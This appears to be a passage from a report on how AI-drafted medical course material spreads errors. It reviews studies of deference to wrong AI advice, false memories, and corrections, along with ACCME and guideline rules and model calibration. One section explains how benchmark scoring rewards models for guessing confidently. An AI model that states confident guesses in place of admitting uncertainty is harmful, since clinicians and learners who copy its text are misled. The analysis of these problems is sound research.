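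The 153 primary care doctors had a harder task. They looked at photographs of many different skin diseases and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. A wrong suggestion can't lower such a low score much, so their accuracy might have held steady even if some of them had believed it. The Pakistani doctors' accuracy could fall much further, since those given sound advice put the right diagnosis first in about nine cases out of ten.

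Experience probably offers some protection. The researchers also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, and Columbia DBMI reports that the students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the experienced doctors did. The lead author suggests that beginners may treat the AI's reasoning as evidence because they have less knowledge to check it against. Knowledge of the particular subject may matter more than seniority. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who deferred most were those who did worst without AI. A senior cardiologist taking a course on skin disease may respond to wrong advice more like the students than like the dermatologists.

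The timing of the AI's suggestion also mattered. Some participants made their own diagnosis before seeing it, while others saw it first. When the suggestion was wrong, both laypeople and doctors did worse if they had seen it first. Zewe reports that the researchers propose that a tool should prompt users for their own hypothesis before offering another.

In most courses, a slide or guideline summary states the answer and the learner reads it. A case-based lesson could instead ask doctors to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the answer. This would help only those who know enough to form a view, and many people take a course because they don't yet know enough.

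### Errors that remained after the AI was off

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes when they no longer have its advice. Participants, who needed no medical knowledge, diagnosed an invented condition called Lindsay Syndrome from pictures of tissue. Each picture was a grid of 2,500 dark pink and light yellow cells. Half of the participants learned that a sample with more dark cells was positive, and the other half learned the reverse. They practised on 12 samples and had to get at least five of the last six right to continue.

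The main task then had two parts. In the first, participants classified 60 samples, ten from each of six mixtures ranging from 80% to 20% dark cells. An orange or blue label above each sample gave the supposed AI's recommendation. The label was right for 50 samples and wrong for all ten with 40% dark cells. None of these ten appeared in the first ten trials, so participants had time to develop some trust in the AI. In the second part, participants classified 25 more samples without labels. These included five with 40% dark cells, the mixture the AI had always got wrong, and five new ones with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer.

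In the experiment with 199 people recruited online, those who saw AI labels misclassified 35% of the key samples, compared with 6% for those who worked alone. After the labels were removed, the first group still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for the second, so nearly half of the gap remained. The first group also classified more of the five ambiguous samples in the direction of the AI's error, 2.9 on average compared with 2.2.

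Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have learned the AI's faulty rule, or they may have stopped looking carefully and needed time to start again. Carelessness should also have caused mistakes on samples with 60% dark cells, which are just as close to the dividing line. But the group that had used the AI got only 2% of those wrong, so learning the rule seems the better explanation.

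Another of their experiments found that doing the task alone first didn't help. People who began without the AI's labels misclassified 7% of the key samples, then 37% once they had the labels. Those who began with the labels misclassified 37%, then 33% once the labels were removed. The dermatology researchers had people judge each case before seeing the advice on it, which is a different safeguard from practising on earlier cases.

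Other researchers have found the same tendency in other tasks. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people became more biased after repeatedly interacting with biased AI systems, including a widely used image generator.

### Whether a warning helps

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the task with warnings at the start. In the first of three experiments, 175 university students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The true error rate was 16.7%. The other two experiments recruited people online and used a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. They also moved the AI's errors to the samples with 60% dark cells. The last experiment added a group that read the warning but never had AI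 help.

| Experiment | What participants read | Key samples wrong, AI on | Key samples wrong, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, never any AI help | 4% | 6% |

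The students who read "20% wrong" made the fewest errors, as Vicente and Matute had predicted. But they did significantly better than the uninformed students only in the second half of the assisted trials, and the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not significant at any stage. Developers and course providers can state the error rate instead of the accuracy rate without losing any information, but the evidence that this works better is weak.

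The general warning had a clear effect in the second experiment and a doubtful one in the third. In the third, warned people followed the AI's mistakes almost as often as unwarned people while it was on, and both groups did far worse than people who worked alone. Once the AI was off, only the unwarned group still differed significantly from the people who had never used it, and Vicente and Matute take this as a sign that the warning reduced what people learned. However, when the warned and unwarned groups are compared directly, the difference (15% and 24%) was not significant. Warned people did make fewer errors after the AI was off in all three experiments, so a warning probably helps a little.

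Knowing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to keep people from following them. In the first experiment, the uninformed students estimated its error rate most accurately of the three groups, at 22.3%, yet they followed its wrong labels most often. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who used the AI said they had noticed errors. In the first two experiments, warnings did not significantly change how people classified the ambiguous samples.

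These participants could see from the sample itself that the label was wrong, an advantage learners seldom have. Someone who reads a wrong dose in a course has nothing on the page to compare it with. But the participants were not clinicians, and a doctor responsible for real patients might look more carefully. The online versions took about 14 minutes in total, so "after the AI was off" means minutes later, and nobody tested whether the faulty rule survived until the next day.

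### False summaries and memory

A false summary can also change what people remember of something they saw themselves. The Russian news report *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (Хусаинов, 2026) describes an experiment in which Mattea Sim of Georgetown University and colleagues showed 328 American adults a 25-second animation of a car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian. The junction had either a stop sign or a yield sign. One or two days later, the participants read a summary based on ChatGPT's description, in which the researchers had sometimes switched the sign, and then answered questions about the original video.

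Of the participants who read the accurate summary, 83.6% named the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the false one. Participants correctly answered an average of 91.4% of the questions about minor details, so they remembered the video in general.

The researchers also told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Among people who read the false version, 46.3% of those told it was by AI and 43.4% of those told it was by a transcriber remembered the right sign, and the difference was not significant. The trial in Pakistan lacked this comparison. The result supports the view of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu that the source matters little, and suggests that an "AI-generated" label on a course would not, by itself, keep learners from absorbing its errors.

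An earlier experiment, *Slip Through the Chat* by Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, found a weaker effect from summaries. It compared misleading summaries with chatbots that slipped false details into a conversation. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, people who read the misleading summary had only slightly more false memories than people who had read nothing false, and the difference could have been due to chance. The misleading chatbot had the largest effect. Courses that include an AI tutor may therefore carry more risk than courses that learners only read, though one experiment is weak evidence.

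Actively looking for errors seems to protect people better than a label does. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-written police report about it. False details in the report made people's memory of the incident less accurate. Asking them to look for errors in the report largely reduced this effect, as did letting them watch footage from an officer's body camera.

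Those participants had already read the correct information and could check the report against it. A doctor who learned the right dose years ago and now reads a wrong one in a refresher course is in a similar position. The doctor's knowledge may well be stronger than a memory of one road sign, because regularly prescribing the drug has reinforced it. Someone who first learns about the drug in the course has no earlier memory to check the dose against.

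### Why a correction may not undo the error

Some learners may keep using a false claim even after the provider corrects the course and notifies everyone who took it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. They usually study it with a story about a warehouse fire, told in 10 to 15 short statements. An early statement suggests that someone had stored flammable liquids carelessly, and a later one withdraws this. Participants then answer questions about the fire, such as what could have caused the explosions. Researchers compare their answers with those of people who never read the correction and people who never read the false claim.

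*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* summarises the usual result, which is that people who read a correction rely on the false claim less than people who did not, but often more than people who never encountered the claim. Forgetting the correction does not fully explain this. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect*, the false claim can affect people's reasoning even when they remember the correction, and even when researchers have warned them about this effect.

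One explanation is that people remember both the error and its correction. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* describes a theory in which the two compete whenever someone tries to recall the subject. Each repetition makes the error more familiar, and a person who remembers the claim but forgets where it came from, or that it was false, may take the familiarity as a sign of truth. This would be a particular problem for a claim that a doctor has read in a guideline, heard in a course and then met again in an exam question, and a single email correcting it is unlikely to match that much repetition.

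The continued influence effect does not always occur. *Did he or didn't he?* reports mixed results for false claims about a person's character, and suggests that withdrawn information may persist mainly when it fits with everything else people have learned, for instance because it explains an event. Many medical errors would meet this condition. Purdue's claim that pain protects people from misusing opioids gave doctors a reason to expect addiction to be rare, which might have made the claim harder to correct than a statistic alone. *Vaccination against misinformation* found that warning people about misinformation beforehand reduced the effect.

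The rough estimate of misled learners near the start of the report assumed that a correction works on everyone it reaches. Whether it does matters more as a provider gets better at delivering corrections. In that example, 100 learners adopted an error and the correction never reached 80 of them. If a quarter of the 20 it did reach kept using the error (another invented figure), the number still misled would rise only from 80 to 85. But if the provider improved its mailing list so that the correction missed only 20 learners, a quarter of the 80 it reached would still be misled, and the total would be 40 instead of 20.

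The warehouse experiments may not predict well how doctors respond to corrections. Their participants read a story they had no reason to care about, while a doctor who learns that a dose was dangerous has a strong reason to remember the correction. A doctor may also have given the old dose hundreds of times by then, whereas the participants had no such habit.

### Whether anyone has followed professionals for months

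No published study appears to have followed working professionals for months to see whether they keep an error learned from AI-drafted material. A month is long for this kind of research, and the participants are rarely clinicians. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested over a month how well 67 people could tell real news from fake. Discussing the news items with an AI system made participants less likely to believe the false ones, but did not teach them to spot new ones on their own.

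The longest study of medical learners, by Xin and colleagues, lasted 12 months and surveyed 372 senior students who used AI tools on hospital placements, supervised by experienced doctors. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*. Students who used the tools more later reported better understanding of AI, which was associated with higher scores for critical thinking. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision and real cases may explain why this result is so much better than Teng's. But the students rated themselves, and self-ratings might not reveal the problem found in Teng's experiment and the Pakistani trial, where people's answers got worse while a false explanation was in front of them. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*, a review of AI in medical training, also cautions that surveys showing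 heavy use of AI are not direct evidence that students reason less well.

The closest thing to evidence from ordinary clinical work is a case study by Kwong and colleagues, discussed by Vicente and Matute. A group of clinicians who repeatedly saw an AI model's predictions unintentionally began to make different decisions. Kwong and colleagues believed that the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria and adopted them. This shows how professionals might pick up a model's criteria on the job, but a case study has no comparison group, and those criteria were not necessarily wrong.

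Researchers can't ethically teach doctors a false dose and wait six months to see who prescribes it, but they could study errors that courses have already taught. When a course provider finds such an error, it could send out the correction, test the people who took the faulty version, and compare them with people who took the corrected one. Repeating the test six months later would show how many had gone back to the error.

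## Rules for AI in continuing education and guideline writing

A provider that finds a false claim in one of its courses may need to tell hundreds or thousands of past learners. The rules on this for American doctors' courses come from ACCME or a state body that it recognises. ACCME accredits the hospitals, universities, societies and companies that run the courses. It sets standards and investigates complaints, but does not approve each course before release. A provider that loses accreditation can no longer award the credits that many doctors need to keep their licences.

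### ACCME's guidance on AI

ACCME encourages providers to draft with AI but expects them to review the result to the same standard as human writing. Its *Guidance on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a PDF from November 2025, has almost the same text as the web version dated 30 January 2026.

Some of the guidance is only advice. Providers "should" tell learners when AI helped create or edit slides, texts or tests, though spelling and grammar tools are exempt. ACCME suggests giving the tool's name, version and date of use, what it was for, and who checked the output and how. These details would help an editor who later learns that a model tends to make a particular mistake. They probably help learners less, since an AI label made little difference in the road-sign experiment.

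The rules are firmer for fixed material, such as slides, handouts and tests, which a provider creates once and then distributes. Named, qualified people must review and approve it before learners see it. The provider must check it for factual errors and hallucinations, screen it for bias, and keep version records of who reviewed what, and when. Experienced clinicians must confirm that any recommendations are accurate.

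When a model writes answers on demand, nobody can approve them in advance, so ACCME requires experienced clinicians to oversee the system itself. Learners should also get a reminder that AI makes mistakes and that they remain responsible for clinical decisions. Doctors already earn credit for using such products. In January, Wyanoke Group's *Healio AI Introduces CME Credit for Clinical Search Activity* (2026) announced credit for searches, and each search in UpToDate Expert AI earns 0.5 credit, according to NYU Langone Health's *CME Credit Now Available with UpToDate Expert AI*.

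ACCME does not specify what counts as a check for hallucinations, so a reviewer could claim to have done one after opening every source or after just reading the slides and noticing nothing wrong. This is a serious gap because reviewers in the experiments described earlier missed many errors when they worked from memory.

### The urgent alert of April 2026

Less than three months later, ACCME warned every accredited provider that poorly tested AI learning systems could threaten patient safety. Its *Urgent Alert on the Use of AI in Accredited CE* (2026), dated 14 April, lists seven duties for live AI content. The table combines them with the earlier guidance.

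| | Slides and other fixed material | Live AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Named, qualified people review and approve it | The provider tests the AI on defined clinical scenarios and documents its accuracy |
| What learners hear | Which AI tool helped, and with what (recommended) | That they are using AI, and its limits, including known areas of uncertainty |
| Power to stop it | No specific rule | Designated clinicians can intervene or end the activity |
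| After release | Routine audits (recommended) | Periodic review, new tests when the system or prompts change, prompt correction of errors |
| Records | Who reviewed what, and when | What the AI wrote and how learners used it |

Providers must also keep drug promotion away from learners and define what the AI may be used for. A provider cannot pass responsibility to the company that supplies the AI, and its contract with that company must give it access to the records. ACCME told providers not to offer the AI feature if they cannot ensure proper oversight. It may suspend the accreditation of providers that do not meet these requirements.

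ACCME set no pass mark for the tests. It asks for accuracy and completeness "sufficient to support the intended educational use", which leaves the provider to decide how many scenarios to try and how many errors to accept. A tool that is wrong 3% of the time would still get a perfect score on 100 scenarios about once in 20 attempts (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An average look-up programme has about 59,000 interactions a year, so if each interaction were one answer, a 3% error rate would mean nearly 1,800 wrong answers.

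Universities have passed the rules on to their lecturers, with some changes. VCU Health's *Use of AI in Accredited Continuing Education* (2026) repeats the requirements for fixed material almost word for word. UT Southwestern's notice about the alert omits that the seven duties apply only to live content, so a lecturer could conclude that ACCME also requires them for any slide written with AI. This omission makes the rule look stricter than it is, which is unlikely to cause harm.

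#### What prompted the alert

ACCME has not publicly explained what prompted the alert, which names no incident, provider or product. The first of the seven duties is to keep promotion away from learners, and ACCME also requires this earlier in the alert. ACCME may therefore have been worried about AI tools that show drug advertisements, but this is a guess.

There also seems to be no public record of a sanction over AI. This is only weak evidence that nobody has broken the rules. ACCME keeps its findings confidential and publishes only changes in a provider's accreditation status, so a suspension should become public but an order to correct a course would not. ACCME can also publicise a problem without naming the provider, so the alert may have followed a particular case.

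Companies have continued to launch such products. In July 2026, OpenEvidence began offering continuing education credit through AKH, an outside accredited provider. Under the alert, AKH is responsible for what learners read in the tool, even though OpenEvidence built it.

### McMahon's case for and against AI teaching

ACCME's president, Graham McMahon, discussed the benefits and dangers of these tools in a JAMA opinion article on 21 May 2026. Almanac's *When the Algorithm Teaches* (2026), in the online magazine of the Alliance for Continuing Education in the Health Professions, summarises his argument. A course teaches doctors about typical patients, perhaps months before they see one, whereas an AI tool can answer a question about the patient in the room, so the doctor learns while providing care. McMahon thinks this could reduce errors and make evidence-based treatment more consistent.

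McMahon warns that a fluent AI answer can make doctors feel they understand more than they do. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and people often notice it only when they have to explain the subject themselves. ACCME's *When the Algorithm Teaches* (2026) quotes McMahon's description of AI answers as "fluent, structured, and confident, often accompanied by plausible references". In Teng and colleagues' study, even false explanations made students more confident, which fits McMahon's account.

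McMahon also expects doctors to lose skills if they accept AI answers instead of reasoning, and expects them to learn alone instead of talking to colleagues who might notice an error. McMahon wants AI tools to show how uncertain their answers are and carry no advertising, and wants doctors to learn how AI fails.

The evidence for AI's benefits is stronger than the evidence for its long-term risk. In a randomised study by the NOHARM researchers, doctors wrote better plans with a chatbot's help, but the study cannot show whether they would reason better or worse without it a year later. McMahon's worry about lost skills is plausible, and colonoscopy research supports it, but nobody has yet measured how AI-based courses affect doctors' reasoning over years.

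### An invented dosing error in a slide set

Suppose a lecturer asks a model to turn a guideline on a fictional new blood thinner into 40 slides. The guideline recommends 10 mg a day, or 5 mg for patients with severe kidney disease, whose bodies clear the drug more slowly. One slide recommends 10 mg a day for all adults and cites the guideline.

The rule on review before release should stop this error. Under it, a named person approves the slides and an experienced clinician confirms the recommendations. ACCME defines a hallucination as plausible output that contains inaccurate or misleading information, so the missing kidney dose should count as one. An automated reference check would miss this because the guideline exists. A reviewer who knows the drug may also pass the slide because they expect to see 10 mg. They would have to open the guideline to be sure of finding the lower dose, and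 ACCME does not tell them to.

A provider could therefore complete every step and still release the slide. The version record would show who approved it and when, which would help an investigation but wouldn't protect patients.

If the lecturer had built a chatbot instead, the provider would have had to test it on clinical scenarios, which could have included a patient with severe kidney disease. ACCME doesn't require this test for slides, but a provider could still use it by listing a few varied patients and working out what treatment each would receive from a doctor who followed the slides exactly. This should catch some missing warnings that a reviewer reading the slides in order would overlook, although somebody still has to think of the right patients.

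### Whether the provider must tell past learners

Suppose 355 people, ACCME's average for recorded and written material, take the course before a pharmacist notices the wrong dose and emails the provider. A conscientious provider would email all 355, but neither the guidance nor the alert explicitly requires it to contact people who have finished the course. The duty to correct errors promptly applies to live AI content, and even then a provider might fix the system without telling anyone who saw the wrong answer.

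The clear duty to issue corrections comes from ACCME's *Policy Regarding Inquiries and Allegations of Noncompliance* (2021), an older document that does not mention AI. If ACCME finds that a course broke its standard on valid content, the provider must send corrective information to the course's learners, faculty and planners. ACCME approves the wording first. It can also require the provider to tell learners that, in ACCME's opinion, they should not rely on the original information.

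The duty dates from November 2010 and used to be weaker. MM&M (2010) reported that providers could decide how to communicate the correction and did not have to reveal that the course had broken the rules. Murray Kopelow, ACCME's chief executive at the time, said the aim was "not to make the learners further victim of biased information". The Massachusetts Medical Society's *Process for Handling Complaints Related to Continuing Medical Education by MMS-Accredited Providers* still contains a version of the old rule. A doctor who is told the right dose but not that the old one was wrong could mistake the message for a routine update.

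#### How long a formal correction could take

The duty takes effect only if somebody complains or ACCME spots the problem itself. The pharmacist would have to give their name, because ACCME does not pursue anonymous complaints, according to its *Register a Complaint*. ACCME hides the name from the provider as far as it can.

The provider then has 21 days to supply its course materials. If ACCME decides it needs an expert opinion on the content, it asks at least two independent clinicians. Once ACCME alleges a violation, the provider has 30 days to dispute it. If ACCME finds a violation, it can give the provider another 30 days to document how it has corrected the problem. The provider's deadlines add up to 81 days, and the policy sets no time limit for ACCME or its reviewers. The provider can shorten the process at any point by admitting the violation.

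ACCME can suspend the provider's accreditation at once if a credible allegation suggests an immediate danger to patients. Suspension puts pressure on the provider but does not alert the 355 learners to the kidney dose.

An error can also surface too late for ACCME to investigate. ACCME must open its inquiry within 12 months of the end of a live event or the expiry date of a recorded or written course. If the lecturer presented the slides at a conference in March 2026 and the pharmacist noticed the dose in May 2027, ACCME could no longer open an inquiry under this policy. Many of the errors described earlier took more than 12 months to surface, including those in at least half of the retracted trials in the VITALITY study.

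#### People who saw a copy

The duty covers the people connected with the original course. Suppose ten of the 355 learners copied the slide into their own teaching and each showed it to 40 trainees. Those 400 trainees would outnumber the original audience, and they would hear about the error only if the ten learners passed on the correction. ACCME's policy does not require learners to pass on corrections or the provider to look for copies. The version records show who reviewed a slide but not who downloaded it.

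Another accredited provider that reused the slide would be responsible for its own course, but it might never hear about the finding. ACCME could warn all providers about the wrong dose without naming the first one, but it has no obligation to. If the dose is dangerous, it would make sense to publish the correction where anyone searching for the course or the drug could find it, because no mailing list will include everyone who saw a copy.

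### What providers say about cost and workability

No provider seems to have objected publicly to the cost of ACCME's AI rules. The closest thing to a complaint that the rules are hard to apply comes from Vince Loffredo, the Alliance's president, who broadly supports them. In *From Adoption to Accountability* (2026), he wrote that "many of the rules are still being written" and that staff were asking whether AI may draft content, how to disclose its use and who is accountable for errors.

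Under ACCME's guidance, providers may draft with AI but are accountable for the result, and the guidance lists what to disclose. It is less clear how much checking is enough. The answer determines how much time the work takes, since checking every statement by hand is slow.

A month later, Loffredo (2026) returned to workload in *The Risk We Don't See*, arguing that organisations overstretch their staff by adding AI and analytics to existing programmes without dropping anything. Loffredo was criticising the providers' own choices, but the same staff have to arrange the AI reviews.

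Providers may be reluctant to criticise the body that accredits them, so the lack of public objections does not show that the rules are cheap to follow. A small hospital would probably find it harder than a large education company to test a chatbot and monitor it for years. The objection to the cost is weaker for slides, because providers already had to make sure that human-written slides were accurate. Using AI for slides adds to providers' total costs mainly if they produce more courses with it, or if its errors take longer to find.

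### Rules for guideline writers

The Guidelines International Network (GIN) connects more than 100 organisations that write guidelines. Its principles for AI, published in Annals of Internal Medicine as *Guidelines International Network*, cover work from planning a guideline to evaluating its effects. EBGH's *Attenzione all'intelligenza artificiale in medicina* (2025) reprints a passage in which GIN says that using AI is not an "all-or-nothing" decision. A panel might reasonably let a model sort abstracts but not grade recommendations.

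These broad principles leave many decisions to each panel, and GIN is working on a more practical tool. *Protocol for the Creation of the Guidelines International Network–McMaster Guideline Development Checklist* describes plans for an AI extension to an existing checklist for guideline developers. The extension should help panels plan their use of AI and report it openly.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes guidelines and assesses new treatments for the National Health Service. *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026) listed two statements as NICE's current guidance in February. One, *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*, is for manufacturers and others who submit evidence to NICE's evaluation programmes. They must justify their use of AI, discuss it with NICE and consider whether the results are plausible.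 If a more common and explainable method could do the job well, they should present that first.

That statement governs evidence sent to NICE, not the work of the institute's own guideline panels. In the other, a statement of intent about its own work, NICE promises "responsible and effective use of AI" in developing guidelines. This is a goal rather than a procedure that an outsider could check. The difference matters because NICE says in its 2026/27 plan that it is adopting AI across its processes.

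The most detailed rules are for the systematic reviews on which guidelines depend. They come from RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations that four organisations, including Cochrane, endorsed in November 2025. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) explains what the organisations expect of authors. The recommendations were still being revised then, but all three RAISE documents were complete by February 2026, according to STARDIT's *Responsible AI use in Evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* (2026).

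Under RAISE, review authors may use AI if they can show that it will not undermine the review. They should decide this when they plan the review, and either cite evaluations of the tool or test it themselves on their subject. ACCME asks for similar evidence about live AI systems, but for slides it relies on someone checking the finished text. RAISE is more demanding, and Flemyng and colleagues acknowledge that authors must judge whether a tool is worth the effort of testing.

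Authors must also report any AI that "makes or suggests judgements". This includes deciding which studies to include, extracting data, rating the certainty of evidence and drafting text about its overall strength. Help with spelling, grammar or structure generally does not count. The distinction is useful because a model can make weak evidence sound strong while seeming only to improve the prose, as GPT-5.2 did with cautious recommendations on bowel cancer. Most of the reviews that Bastounis and colleagues examined had used AI only for writing up. Whether RAISE would require a full report from them depends on what that writing included.

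Flemyng and colleagues also see a case for using AI to catch human errors. In rapid reviews, one person often screens the abstracts alone, with an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. Suppose an AI tool also screened them and missed 10% of relevant studies (an invented figure), and its mistakes were independent of the person's. If the review kept every study that either selected, the risk would fall to 1.3% (0.13 × 0.10). The improvement would be smaller if both tended to miss the same studies, such as those with badly written abstracts.

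The position statement does not set out how authors should alert guideline panels to an AI error found after a review is published. That leaves only the journal's ordinary corrections, which seem to be rare even for reviews that include retracted trials.

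## How models should signal uncertainty in text that will be copied

Many chatbots show a warning near the answer that AI can make mistakes. If someone pastes the answer into a slide for a training course, the doctors who take the course don't see the warning. Corrections seldom reach everyone who has seen a copy, so it would help if the model marked doubtful claims in the text itself.

To help people who read the copied text, a signal of uncertainty has to appear beside the claim it concerns. The model has to mark the claims most likely to be wrong and leave the sound ones unmarked. Readers have to understand the signal, and it has to remain when people shorten the text. Researchers have studied how accurate such signals are and, to a lesser extent, how readers interpret them. Nobody seems to have measured which signals remain after someone turns a draft into a summary and then a slide.

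The text should also make clear whether the doubt is about the model's recall or about the evidence. A model may be unreliable on a dose that every specialist knows, or it may correctly report a dose that rests on one small study. An editor can resolve doubt about recall by checking the guideline, but checking doesn't make weak evidence stronger.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statement is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare it to weather forecasting. On days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. In the same way, a model is calibrated if, for every confidence level c:

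P(the claim is right | stated confidence = c) = c

This table uses invented figures for 200 claims in a course.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points too confident |
| 70% | 50 | 35 | 70% | None |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 10 points too cautious |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of claims, is (100 × 15 + 50 × 0 + 50 × 10) / 200 = 10 points. The top row should worry a course editor most, because it contains 20 false claims that look safe to approve unchecked.

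To be useful, a model has to be well calibrated and also assign higher confidence to its right claims than to its wrong ones. The model in the table is right about 145 of the 200 claims, or 72.5%. If it attached "72.5% confident" to every claim, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the editor couldn't tell which claims to check first.

Language models can be well calibrated before developers turn them into assistants. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's confidence closely matched its accuracy after the initial training on text, but less closely after the later training on rated answers.

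Developers can train for calibration directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues had a model give a confidence level q with each answer, and rewarded it with:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence but 0.04 at 20%, and a right answer earns more at 90% than at 20%. The model scores highest on average when it states its true chance of being right. This training improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

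### Why models guess instead of leaving a gap

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a student guessing on a multiple-choice test. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by these scores, so they can end up favouring versions that guess.

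Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, propose that tests penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. They set it at t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence they want a model to have before it answers. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should leave a blank. At 80%, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so the model should answer. The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above about 67% confidence. The later version in Nature has 3, but anyone who copied the preprint's figure may still have the wrong one.

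*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made many fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but ordinary scoring gave o4-mini a slightly higher score.

Kalai and colleagues then told four leading models from 2025 how SimpleQA answers would be scored. The models declined more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points all four still scored below zero, so a model that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher. With a 3-point penalty, a score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, so telling a model to answer only if it is 75% sure was not enough to make its answers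 75% reliable.

#### Why the threshold should be higher for a course

This scoring gives a blank no value, but a course editor can look up the answer and fill it in. Suppose, with invented units, that learning a wrong dose instead of the right one does 100 units of harm to each person and that looking up the dose takes 50 units of effort. If one doctor asks a chatbot, a blank is better than an answer only when the answer has more than a 50% chance of being wrong. If 355 people will take the course, a wrong dose could do 35,500 units of harm, but looking up the right one still takes 50 units of effort, so a blank is better whenever the chance of error is above about 0.14%.

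The same answer can therefore be good enough for a private chat but too risky for a slide. A model can't make this distinction without information about where the text will be used, so an author who plans to teach from an answer should say so in the request. The calculation also assumes that the editor fills in every blank correctly, which an editor with hundreds of blanks may not do.

### How often current models guess

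The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 unpublished questions with open answers. Models cannot use search or other tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The firm calculates the share of questions not answered correctly where the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. It calls this the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" is clearer.

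| Model | Date of result | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |

The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Earlier rates may not be comparable because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the question set in late October.

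The guessing rate covers only the questions a model doesn't know the answer to, so a model that knows most of the answers can have a rate of 59% and still get few questions wrong. Combining the rates with the other October scores shows how three of the models did per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
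| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

The figures for Opus 5.5 are inferred from its overall score of 48, assuming the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The published scores of the two Gemini models fit that formula.

Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers, and someone who wants a quick answer might prefer it. But Argon's pattern has an advantage for text that other people will copy. An editor who used Argon would have 50 blanks to fill and 2 hidden errors. With Opus 5.5, the editor would have only 17 blanks but would need to check about 82 confident answers to find the 17 wrong ones.

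A model can also get a low guessing rate by declining to answer nearly every question. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. None of these figures is an error rate for AI-drafted courses, because the questions are hard and cover many subjects, and a course author would normally give the model a guideline or let it search.

### How readers judge a model's confidence

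Even a well-calibrated model misleads people if its wording doesn't convey how confident it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

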